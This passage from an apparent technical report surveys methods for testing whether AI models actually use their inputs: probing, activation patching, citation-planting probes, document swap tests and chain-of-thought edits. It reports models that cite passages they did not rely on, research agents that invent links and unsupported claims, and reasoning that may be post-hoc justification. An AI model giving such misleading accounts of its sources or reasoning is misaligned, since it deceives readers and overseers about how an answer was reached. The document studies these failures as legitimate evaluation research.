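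Leave-one-out scores can also change greatly as words are removed. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, removing one supposedly unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A heat map of word importance therefore describes the model's response to one exact wording and may not hold for a slightly shorter one.

To fix this, Feng and colleagues trained their models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs while still answering complete ones. Accuracy on normal examples hardly changed. The average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, but the average reduced SNLI hypothesis grew only from 1.5 to 2.2 words, which is still too short to make sense of.

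### Choosing a repair

Several of these repairs change the model or the question, so a tester has to choose one that fits the claim under test.

| Repair | Question it answers | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove groups of sources, or calculate Shapley values | How much do the sources contribute, allowing for copies? | The number of runs doubles with each source; Shapley values alone don't separate redundant sources from jointly necessary ones |
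| Fit a linear model to random removals, as in ContextCite | Which sentences made this statement more likely? | A fact that appears many times can seem unimportant |
| Drop patches or block attention | How does this model respond when a part is absent? | Not every model allows it, and the remaining input may still be unusual |
| Train the model on erased inputs | What does a model that is used to gaps depend on? | The model has changed and may have learned to guess from fragments |
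| Retrain from scratch, as in ROAR | Is the remaining input enough for a new model? | It tests a different model, costs a lot, and the mask may reveal the answer |
| Fill gaps from nearby pixels, as in ROAD | Which pixels matter to the original model, with less help from the mask's shape? | It favors blurry maps and applies only to images |
| Try several replacement values | Does the conclusion depend on the filler? | All the fillers may look strange to the model |
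| Compare with randomly chosen parts | Do the chosen parts matter more than others of the same size? | A model that recognizes the test can still inflate its score |
| Train the model to be unsure about reduced inputs | Does confidence fall when too little remains? | The model has changed, and some meaningless fragments still keep their answers |

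## Erasing evidence inside the network

A tester who has a model's weights can leave the input intact and erase evidence after the model has read it. This can reveal the route evidence takes to an answer, and whether information inside the model affects what it writes.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called an MLP transforms the numbers at each token separately. The numbers at any point are called *activations*. Unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with the input. When the refund agent reads an account record, the record can affect its decision only through the activations at the record's tokens.

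### Setting one unit to zero

The simplest intervention erases one number at a time. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, trained small networks to label words, for example by part of speech. They then set one dimension of the word's representation, or one unit in a later layer, to zero and reran the trained network. They measured a dimension's importance as the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, averaged over examples.

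With one popular set of 50-dimensional word representations, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When the researchers removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became dominant instead. When they removed both, importance spread across most of the other dimensions, and performance didn't drop. Both dimensions tracked how common a word is. A unit can therefore matter a lot to one trained network even though other units hold enough information to replace it.

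### Removing a property

Evidence is usually spread over many units, so later methods erase a property instead of individual units. They start from a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by removing what the probe found:

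1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relied on. (A direction is a weighted combination of units.) If W holds the probe's weights and h the activations, this replaces h with Ph, where P is chosen so that WPh = 0.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe beats always giving the most common label.
4. Pass the cleaned activations to the rest of the model and measure how its output changes.

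They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how often it predicted the right word, which was 94% of the time before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Some of the results are below, in percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction without the property | Without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
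| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could detect phrase boundaries fairly well, yet removing them didn't hurt BERT's performance. This result applies only to the last layer, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. The effect also depends on the task. When the researchers hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing phrase ends lowered its score by 1.5 points.

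The last row shows how erasing one property can damage others. The procedure removed up to 738 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions, so removing directions at random also severely harmed the model's performance. As a check, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the model as extra input and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for the other properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the erasure must have removed other information too.

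*Causal Abstraction* (2023) counts an erasure as successful only if it degrades the behavior tied to the concept and leaves other behavior unchanged. This is hard when concepts share neurons. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) proposes strongly suppressing a neuron only when its value falls in the range specific to the target concept.

An erasure can also remove too little. Later methods such as LEACE replace the repeated training with a single formula, but they are still linear. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) points out that concept erasure removes only what a specified family of classifiers could recover. If the output doesn't change after an erasure, the model may be using a trace that a linear probe can't find.

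Probes can also miss directions that influence the output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examines a direction in Qwen3-VL-8B that strongly affected the output when researchers altered it. A probe on that direction distinguished two kinds of task with only 54% accuracy, barely above chance, while random directions averaged 82.5%.

### Patching and blocking attention

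*Activation patching* is a swap test inside the network. For the refund agent, it would work like this:

1. Run the agent on a record with two charges and save the activations at the record's tokens in one layer.
2. Run it again on a record with one charge, worded so that the tokens line up.
3. During the second run, overwrite the activations at the record's tokens with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the decision moves toward that of the first run.

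Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used patching and probes on a vision model that counts black shapes on a grid. In the middle layers, they copied the activations for one shape in a two-shape image onto the same shape in a one-shape image. This changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although probes could decode little about the total in those layers. In the final layers, probes decoded the total from the shapes' activations with over 90% accuracy, but patching those activations had no effect. The model makes its prediction from a separate summary token, which apparently no longer used the shapes' activations by then.

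A tester can also *block attention*, which leaves the evidence in the input but stops the answer's position from attending to it in chosen layers. The evidence can still reach the answer indirectly, through other tokens. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tests models on a fact in the prompt, that the user's dog is called Pepper. Patching the activations at the name recovered the fact's whole effect, except in the last layers. Blocking the answer's attention to the name removed only 59% of the fact's benefit, and only when the block covered the last few layers. The rest reached the answer through other tokens. To cut off the evidence completely, a tester would have to block every later token from attending to it, which is close to deleting it from the input. Some models also have layers that merge all earlier tokens into one state, which leaves no single link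 to block.

Patching can fail if it comes too late. Wang and Lu studied classifiers that rely on visual cues such as the background behind a bird. They replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from an image without the cue, and measured

W = (z(x) − z_patched) / (z(x) − z(x without the cue)),

where z is the score of the original label. A value of 1 means that the patch has the same effect as removing the cue from the image. W stayed high in early layers but typically collapsed between 57% and 66% of the way through the network, by which time the cue's influence had spread elsewhere. A late patch with no effect is therefore poor evidence of bypass, and a tester should patch at several depths.

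### Retrieved text or memory

These methods can help show whether an answer comes from the supplied text or from what the model learned in training. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models on false statements, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The study identified "context heads", attention heads that push the answer toward the text, and "memory heads", which push it toward the remembered fact. Suppressing the five strongest context heads reduced the share of answers that followed the text by 31, 41 and 83 percentage points in three base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Suppressing random heads in the late layers had almost no effect.

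The instruction-tuned versions followed one-sentence falsehoods in 22% to 37% of cases, compared with 65% to 87% for the base models. When the same falsehood came in a coherent passage, they followed it in 88% to 99% of cases. The result of a swap test can therefore depend on how the replacement evidence is written, since a model may ignore a blunt edit but follow a realistic document.

A list of context heads may not be reliable on new material. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites earlier findings that context and memory heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Irrelevant text can also make models disregard the answer they had learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study in which adding an unrelated passage had this effect in over 60% of cases. A run with an irrelevant document therefore can't replace a run with no document when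 measuring the prior answer.

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave vision-language models a retrieved text that contradicted a known fact, then either named the subject of that fact or showed a picture of it. When asked who made an artwork, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the remembered answer 4% of the time if the prompt named the work and 52% if it showed the work. Most other models had similar gaps on some questions, but Gemma-3-27B had only small ones, often in the opposite direction.

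To find the cause, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's tokens to the retrieved text. For named subjects, this shifted the models' answers strongly toward memory. When the researchers repeated the block but restored the MLP outputs at those tokens to their values from a normal run, most of the shift disappeared. This suggests that attention to conflicting text normally suppresses the MLPs that retrieve the remembered fact. For pictured subjects, blocking attention made little difference, probably because the models identify the subject too late for the suppression to work.

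### Looking for mirages in the activations

*Mirage Probes* applies probing to the hardest case for image tests, where the model receives an image but its answer may not depend on it. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question four times, and the model under test answered every version with and without the image. The researchers labeled a response given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model answered that it couldn't tell. When versions of one question produced both labels, they kept one response of each kind, so the two responses in a pair shared an image and had nearly the same question.

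Linear probes could partly distinguish mirage from non-mirage responses in both open models in the main results. Depending on the benchmark, probes on the activations passed between layers were 65% to 75% accurate for Ovis2.5-2B and 57% to 72% accurate for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 50% for chance. Probes also detected the difference in the outputs of MLPs and attention heads, but not in the part of the model that first processes the image. The researchers dropped a third model because it gave too few non-mirage responses.

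A control classifier trained on only the words of the responses scored between 45% and 67% on the paired data. The probes beat it in every comparison except one, where Ovis had only 18 training examples. But on unpaired data, the word classifier beat the linear probes trained on the activations passed between layers in every comparison. Without the pairing, the probes could therefore have been picking up differences in wording.

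Some of the higher scores may be inflated. The score reported for attention heads is the best test score among all heads and layers, and picking the best favors lucky results. Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image reached 97%, but the labels also come from comparing runs with and without the image, so some of that accuracy may come from how the labels were made.

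The labels are only a proxy for bypass, since a model may check an answer against the image even if it would give the same answer without it. *Mirage Probes* suggests that some mirages come from a false internal picture and others from patterns in text, but calls its evidence correlational because it includes no intervention. A stronger test would erase the direction the probe found and check whether the model's answers about real images change.

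### Abnormal activations

An erased activation, like an erased word or pixel, has to be replaced with something. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral replacement. Two common alternatives are *mean ablation*, which uses the average activation over many inputs, and *resample ablation*, which uses the activation from another input. Both keep the model closer to its normal state, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they delete only information that varies across those inputs. For example, if every record in a test set shows a double charge, averaging activations over the records won't remove that information.

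Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It can delete useful information, or it can insert misleading information, which they call "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that changes the model's output least:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L(M(X, a), M(X)) ],

where M(X) is the normal output for input X, M(X, a) is the output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the mean for the median component. The excess damage from zero and the mean was therefore due to spoofing.

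Another fix is to add a control run that makes a meaningless change of the same size. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, replaced each block's output with its mean, then repeated the test with the same change shuffled across units. In the smallest MambaVision image model, the real and shuffled changes did almost equal damage on average, so the loss mostly reflected the size and location of the change. In another model, DeiT-Small, the real changes did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled ones, so the control can detect lost content when there is some.

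Patching uses activations from real runs, but mixing two runs can still create an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one point on the edge with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point √2 r from the center, outside the circle. Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate a pathway that the model does not normally use and produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

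Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. The distance between a patched activation and natural ones poorly predicted whether a success came through a planted pathway. They proposed a check that limits later units to their normal ranges and measures how much of the result disappears. It worked well when the pathway pushed individual units out of range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal.

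In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, this check flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successes on one grammar task. All of these flagged successes came from a method that searches for a direction that changes the answer while avoiding the main known directions, so such searches need more scrutiny than ordinary patches.

### Self-repair

Later parts of a network can compensate for a removed part, so a small drop in performance doesn't mean the part was unused. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this for single attention heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, later components have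 made up the other 0.3.

Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a routine step that rescales activations before the output. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss, so a tester can't correct for it with a fixed factor.

Removing components in groups can reveal reliance that removing them one at a time understates, as with redundant documents. In Kousar and Zia's models, removing all blocks of one type caused a loss 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block separately. Shuffled changes to the same groups compounded much less, so most of the extra loss came from removing what the blocks jointly contributed.

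### What access to weights adds

An auditor who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can still run a swap test on the account record, but can't run probes, erase a property, block attention or patch activations.

Suppose the agent approves a refund whatever the record shows. An auditor with access to the weights could train a probe on the activations at the point where the agent starts writing its decision. If the probe can recover the number of charges in the record, that information reached this point but didn't affect the decision. If it can't, the information may have been lost earlier in the network. These two faults probably need different fixes, but an auditor can't tell them apart from the agent's outputs alone.

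The internal experiments described here used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and their findings may not carry over to larger ones. Auditors of a closed model would need its developer to grant access or run the tests. If a product is built on an open base model, auditors may be able to start with that model, since Pandere and colleagues found that mostly the same heads mattered before and after instruction tuning.

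A clear result from changing the input outweighs a conflicting result from inside the network. If replacing the record reliably changes the decision but blocking attention to it doesn't, the decision depends on the record, and information from the record is still reaching the decision by a path that wasn't blocked.

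## Testing whether a cited document was used

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model usually ends each statement with the number of a retrieved passage so that readers can look up the source. The passage can support the statement even if the model didn't use it, in which case the citation is correct but not faithful. For example, a model might answer from memory that Berlin is Germany's capital, then cite a passage that says so.

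Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to attach to it. Wallat and colleagues call the resulting citations unfaithful by design. A model that reads the documents first and then writes its answer and citations together may cite faithfully, but this needs testing.

Wallat and colleagues derive two conditions for a faithful citation. If a tester changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on another source, such as its memory. If a tester adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should not change either.

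### The planting probe

The planting probe checks whether citations stay where they were. Wallat and colleagues designed it for Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters built to give cited answers. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it on smaller models. One of their cases shows the steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it names Heath Ledger and cites passage 1, an article about Ledger.
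2. The tester copies a few words of that sentence to the end of a passage it didn't cite. Here the words are "Heath Ledger plays the", and passage 4 is a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentions neither Ledger nor the film.
3. The model answers the question again, with the altered passage in place of the original one.
4. The tester finds the sentence that best matches the first answer and checks which passage it cites.

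The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

In tests of Command R+, Wallat and colleagues planted words in three kinds of document. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These figures cover only the reruns in which the original statement reappeared, and there was no control run to show how often the model would have cited the same document without the planted words.

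### The no-planting control

Khan and Bhuyan add that control and subtract it:

attributable rate = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control).

The first term is the share of cases in which the model cites the passage with the planted words, and the second is the share in which it cites the passage without them.

In the main version of the test, the tester plants the words in a retrieved passage that the sentence didn't cite. Deleting the words restores the original input exactly. Because the model always picks its most probable next word, it then repeats its original answer, so the control rate is zero and the raw rate needs no correction.

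The control matters much more when the tester plants words in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. If the tester counts a citation anywhere in the answer, the control rate is 100%, because the tester chose these passages from those the answer cited. Without that control, the raw rates of 79% to 90% on the four datasets would suggest widespread post-rationalization. On one dataset, the model cited the passage in 58 of 69 cases with the planted words and in all 69 without them, an effect of −15.9 percentage points. Across the four datasets, the effect ranges from −10.4 to −21.1 points.

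A rate that starts at 100% can only fall, and any edit that disturbs the answer will lower it, so these negative numbers don't mean that planted words repel citations. Khan and Bhuyan also did a narrower count, which included only cases where the citation on the sentence that supplied the words moved to the altered passage. In that count, the control rate is almost zero and the effect is positive, at 10.6 to 19.7 points. Only one dataset had enough questions of this kind for a reliable estimate.

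The main version has a similar weakness in the other direction, because a rate that starts at zero can only rise. Adding four unrelated words to a passage might also change a few citations, and a control that adds nothing can't detect this. A better control would plant unrelated text of the same length. Some evidence suggests that stray citations are rare. When Khan and Bhuyan inserted a passage from a different question and planted nothing in it, the models cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases. But a passage on the right topic might attract more.

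### Rewarding correct answers doesn't fix citations

Khan and Bhuyan used the probe to ask whether training a model to find correct answers also improves its citations. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. All four models received the same five passages for each question. These are the attributable rates from the main version, in percent:

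| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

On NQ and HAGRID, about one in seven of the base model's citations followed the planted words. None of the agents did detectably better. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3 points worse than the base model.

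The experiment could reliably detect a change of about 7 points, so it may have missed a smaller improvement on the Wikipedia datasets. The result isn't surprising, because the reward didn't depend on which passage the agent cited.

The agents were also tested under unfamiliar conditions. They had learned to run their own searches over several turns, but Khan and Bhuyan switched searching off so that every model had the same evidence. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the NQ questions and the base model 30%, perhaps because Search-R1 would normally have searched again. The comparison also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any further training on search tasks.

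### What a moved citation leaves open

A citation that moves to the planted words shows that the model chose the label by surface wording, but not which passage shaped the answer. In the Joker example, the model may have read Ledger's name in the article both times and attached the wrong number the second time, or it may have already known the answer. The probe can't distinguish these cases because the answer stays the same. A citation that doesn't move doesn't prove that the model used the passage either, since the model could answer from memory and then carefully pick a passage that supports the answer.

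Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that, on a more charitable reading, citing the altered passage could count as following instructions. Their prompt told the models to answer only from the passages, and the planting had put the words of the claim into the altered one. They didn't check by hand how often this reading fits.

Evidence from a model's activations makes the surface-wording account more plausible. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, and copied activations between the two runs. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The activations at a name apparently encode that it also appears in the document. Activations at the answer were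 not among those that most affected the citation, so the model may determine whether to cite in parallel with producing the answer. Van Dort and Heuss tested one small model with one document at a time, and didn't trace how it produced the answers.

### Removing the document

To learn whether an answer depended on a document, a tester has to remove or change the document. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research agent that works from a private collection of papers, and reports a removal test with 50 questions that each depend on a single paper. The developers blocked internet access so that the agent couldn't fetch the missing paper elsewhere. Without the paper, the agent declined to answer 80% to 89% of the questions it had answered correctly with it, depending on the underlying model. In other cases it gave a wrong answer.

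Declining to answer when the paper is missing is the right response, but it shows only that the agent needs the paper to be available. The software around the model routes questions with no available source through a separate "not in corpus" path, so some refusals may reflect that path more than how the model reads.

Removing a passage also doesn't reliably show whether an answer came from the passage or from memory, because a model that took its answer from the passage may give the same answer from memory once the passage is gone. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) removed one passage at a time and measured how well the drop in an answer's likelihood separated answers that came from the passages from those that came from memory. Across six models, the AUC was between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

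### Changing the fact in every passage

Abbas and colleagues used a swap test to decide which answers came from memory. They found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one everywhere in the passages, and asked the model again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the new value, and from memory if it repeated the old one.

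| Model | Answers from memory | Of those, with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models cited a passage for nearly all of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as for answers they drew from the passages. A reader therefore can't tell the two kinds of answer apart by checking whether there is a citation.

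The rates depend on how the passages are edited. In an earlier version, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not their titles, which sometimes still gave the old value, and this roughly doubled the rates. For the 14B model, larger changes also raised the rate, from 8.5% when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years to 17.6% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date may still have relied on the original passage, so small, believable changes probably give the better estimate.

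Models can also detect the edit. In about a quarter of its cases, the 14B model gave both the passage's value and the one from memory, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. The table counts these 140 answers as coming from the passages. Without them, the share from memory would be 56 of 280, or 20%. Neither figure is clearly right, because these answers used both the passage and memory.

Abbas and colleagues then tried the usual automatic check, in which a small language-inference model judges whether a passage supports the claim. The check did no better than chance at separating the two kinds of answer. They say the failure is structural, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote.

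That reasoning holds for ordinary passages, but it doesn't explain this result, because the edit made every passage contradict the remembered value. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 cited passages contained the date in the answer, so a careful reader could have caught every mismatch. The checker seems to have missed the changed dates. A better checker would catch them, but it would still approve a remembered answer if the cited passage happened to agree with it.

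### How often models keep their prior answer

Studies of conflict between documents and memory use the same kind of swap, usually to test whether false documents mislead a model. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions with documents altered by varying amounts. When the model's prior answer was right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus kept its own answer 58.5% of the time, GPT-4o 32.7% and Llama-3 20.8%. Models followed the document less often when the alteration was larger or when they had been more confident in their prior answer. In one example, GPT-4o's prior answer for the maximum daily dose of a drug was 20 mg. It changed its answer to 45 mg when an altered document gave that figure, but answered 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

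Newer models follow documents even more readily in some settings. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* gave five models a single sentence with a false answer, under three conditions. The table shows how often each model adopted it:

| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Shown after the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
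| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

The instruction made the biggest difference for most models. Well-known facts were also harder to override. After GPT-5.5 had given its own answer, it changed that answer for 95% of obscure facts but only 71% of famous ones.

Without documents, these models failed to answer 38% to 60% of the questions correctly. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without documents. They edited one statement in a passage to support a specific wrong answer and measured how often the model gave that answer. On trivia questions, seven commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave it in 20% to 25% of cases on average when told to trust the documents even if the documents seemed mistaken.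 The average fell to between 8% and 13% when the prompt allowed the models to rely on what they knew. Each range covers different positions of the edited statement in the passage.

The lower rates may also come from the edit itself, since the rest of an edited passage can still fit the original answer. *Three Regimes* uses this to explain a disagreement between older studies. Models kept their own answer about 47% of the time when researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, but they followed fluent, newly written passages about 96% of the time. To learn how a deployed system behaves, a tester should therefore keep its usual prompt and make the replacement document read naturally.

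Search agents trained by reinforcement learning were much easier to mislead in the trivia test, averaging 44% to 52% when told to trust the documents and 36% to 40% otherwise. Zhou and colleagues caution that each model faced a different set of questions, so training may not be the cause. The citations of one of these agents, Search-R1, followed planted words about as often as its base model's did. So an agent can depend heavily on its documents and still cite them badly.

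### Research reports written by several agents

Long research reports are also harder to test because a claim can pass through several agents before it reaches the reader. The most basic check is whether the cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten models and agents, mostly released in 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't work, and 3% to 13% had no copy in the Internet Archive either, which suggests that the model invented them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could call a link checker and correct their own citations, confirmed broken links fell below 1% for each model.

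A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied three open-source systems in which searcher agents summarize web pages, researcher agents turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's.

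To find where the errors began, they compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. They sorted the errors into four types:

- The material doesn't support the sentence.
- The sentence relies on material that had no citation.
- The agent dropped the citation.
- The agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all.

Each faulty sentence in the final report was traced back from the orchestrator to the agent that introduced the error. In AI-Q, 84.7% of these errors began with the orchestrator, and most were citation mistakes. The researcher agents made mistakes more often (in 71% of sampled sentences, against 31% for the orchestrator), but many of their sentences never reached the report.

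One error in AI-Q began with a search summary about a US Space Force office. The summary included a claim that the office would feed tracking data into shared databases, which appeared in none of the retrieved pages. A researcher agent repeated the claim and attached links to real articles, and the orchestrator repeated both. Each agent had reported its input accurately, so checking its output against that input would not reveal the error. Finding it requires comparing the claim with the original pages.

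Support checks can therefore find invented claims and lost citations, and can often identify the agent responsible. They are imperfect, since the automatic labels matched human ones for 76% of 50 sentences. Based on their findings, Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator original excerpts instead of the researchers' notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Each change raised the share of supported sentences by about 5 percentage points, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points.

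Comparing an agent's output with its input can also reveal some claims drawn from memory. In one AI-Q report, the orchestrator described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for safer food. Parts of the sentence were not in the orchestrator's input, yet the cited page discussed some of them. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model already knew about the study. Such a claim could pass a check against the cited page alone, even though the agent couldn't have taken it from its input.

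If the input contains the claim, no support check can show whether the agent took it from there or remembered it. To find out, a tester would have to change the fact in the retrieved pages before the first agent reads them, rerun the whole system and see whether the report changes.

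## Editing the written reasoning before an answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A model produces this text one token at a time, using everything it has already written, so an early step can influence later steps and the answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought because this helps the models solve hard problems. But the reasoning could also be a justification for an answer the model had already reached, and the text might look the same.

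To test whether a model's answer relied on its written reasoning, a tester can edit that reasoning, as they would a retrieved document, and let the model answer from the edited version.

### Cutting, corrupting, blanking and rewording

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four such tests:

| Test | What the tester does | Does the model rewrite later steps? | Possibility under test |
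|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the reasoning after some sentence and asks for the answer | No | The model had settled on the answer before the reasoning ended |
| Mistake insertion | Replaces one sentence with a wrong version | Yes | The model ignores what the reasoning says |
| Filler | Replaces all the reasoning with dots | No | Reasoning helps only by giving the model more room to compute |
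| Paraphrase | Rewords the opening sentences | Yes | The wording holds information that people can't see |

In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model had correctly multiplied these to get 7.2%. For the mistake test, the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model continued from there and got 6%. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%, which shows that its answer depended on the altered step.

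Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat model with eight multiple-choice datasets. For truncation, they plotted how often the shortened reasoning led to the same answer as the full reasoning, and measured the area above the curve, which is 0 if cutting the reasoning never changes the answer. The area was 0.44 for algebra word problems and 0.02 for easy science questions. It was 0.26 for a set of logic questions, although reasoning raised accuracy on them by only about one point, so an answer can depend on reasoning that hardly improves accuracy. Filler didn't raise accuracy, and paraphrasing left it almost unchanged.

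These numbers are out of date because the model wrote an average of four sentences per question, while current reasoning models write much more and check their work as they go. That checking changes how a tester should interpret an answer that stays the same after the reasoning is edited.

### Models that correct the inserted mistake

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the mistake test on nine open-weight reasoning models. They took 600 mathematics problems that all the models had solved and stopped each chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each point they made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, an invented fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued eight times. In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct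 answer for nearly every problem. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after up to five wrong steps in the same chain.

The text shows that the models did not ignore their reasoning, although the 2023 scoring would count these unchanged answers as evidence that they did. After an invented fact about multiplying by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and set up the correct equation. About 15% of sentences in unedited reasoning express doubt. That share rose sharply after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences.

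These doubts seem to help. On logic problems, the researchers added the word "Wait" after an unrelated passage placed early in the reasoning. The share of problems on which most continuations were correct rose by 20.5 percentage points.

Paraphrasing, by contrast, lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change and cut the share of doubtful sentences to 7% or 8%. It may have lowered accuracy by removing the model's habit of questioning itself. This explanation is simpler than a hidden code in the wording, which someone running the 2023 paraphrase test might infer from the same result.

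### Project Ariadne: a correction counted as a violation

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applies the mistake test to an agent built on GPT-4o. The procedure replaces the first step of the agent's reasoning with one that contradicts it, and the agent then writes new later steps and a new answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rates the similarity S between the old and new answers from 0 to 1. The agent's sensitivity to the edit is

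φ = 1 − S.

A case counts as a violation if the contradiction is strong enough and S is still above a threshold. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. Khanzadeh concludes that reasoning on factual topics is mostly "Reasoning Theater", with the answer coming from memory.

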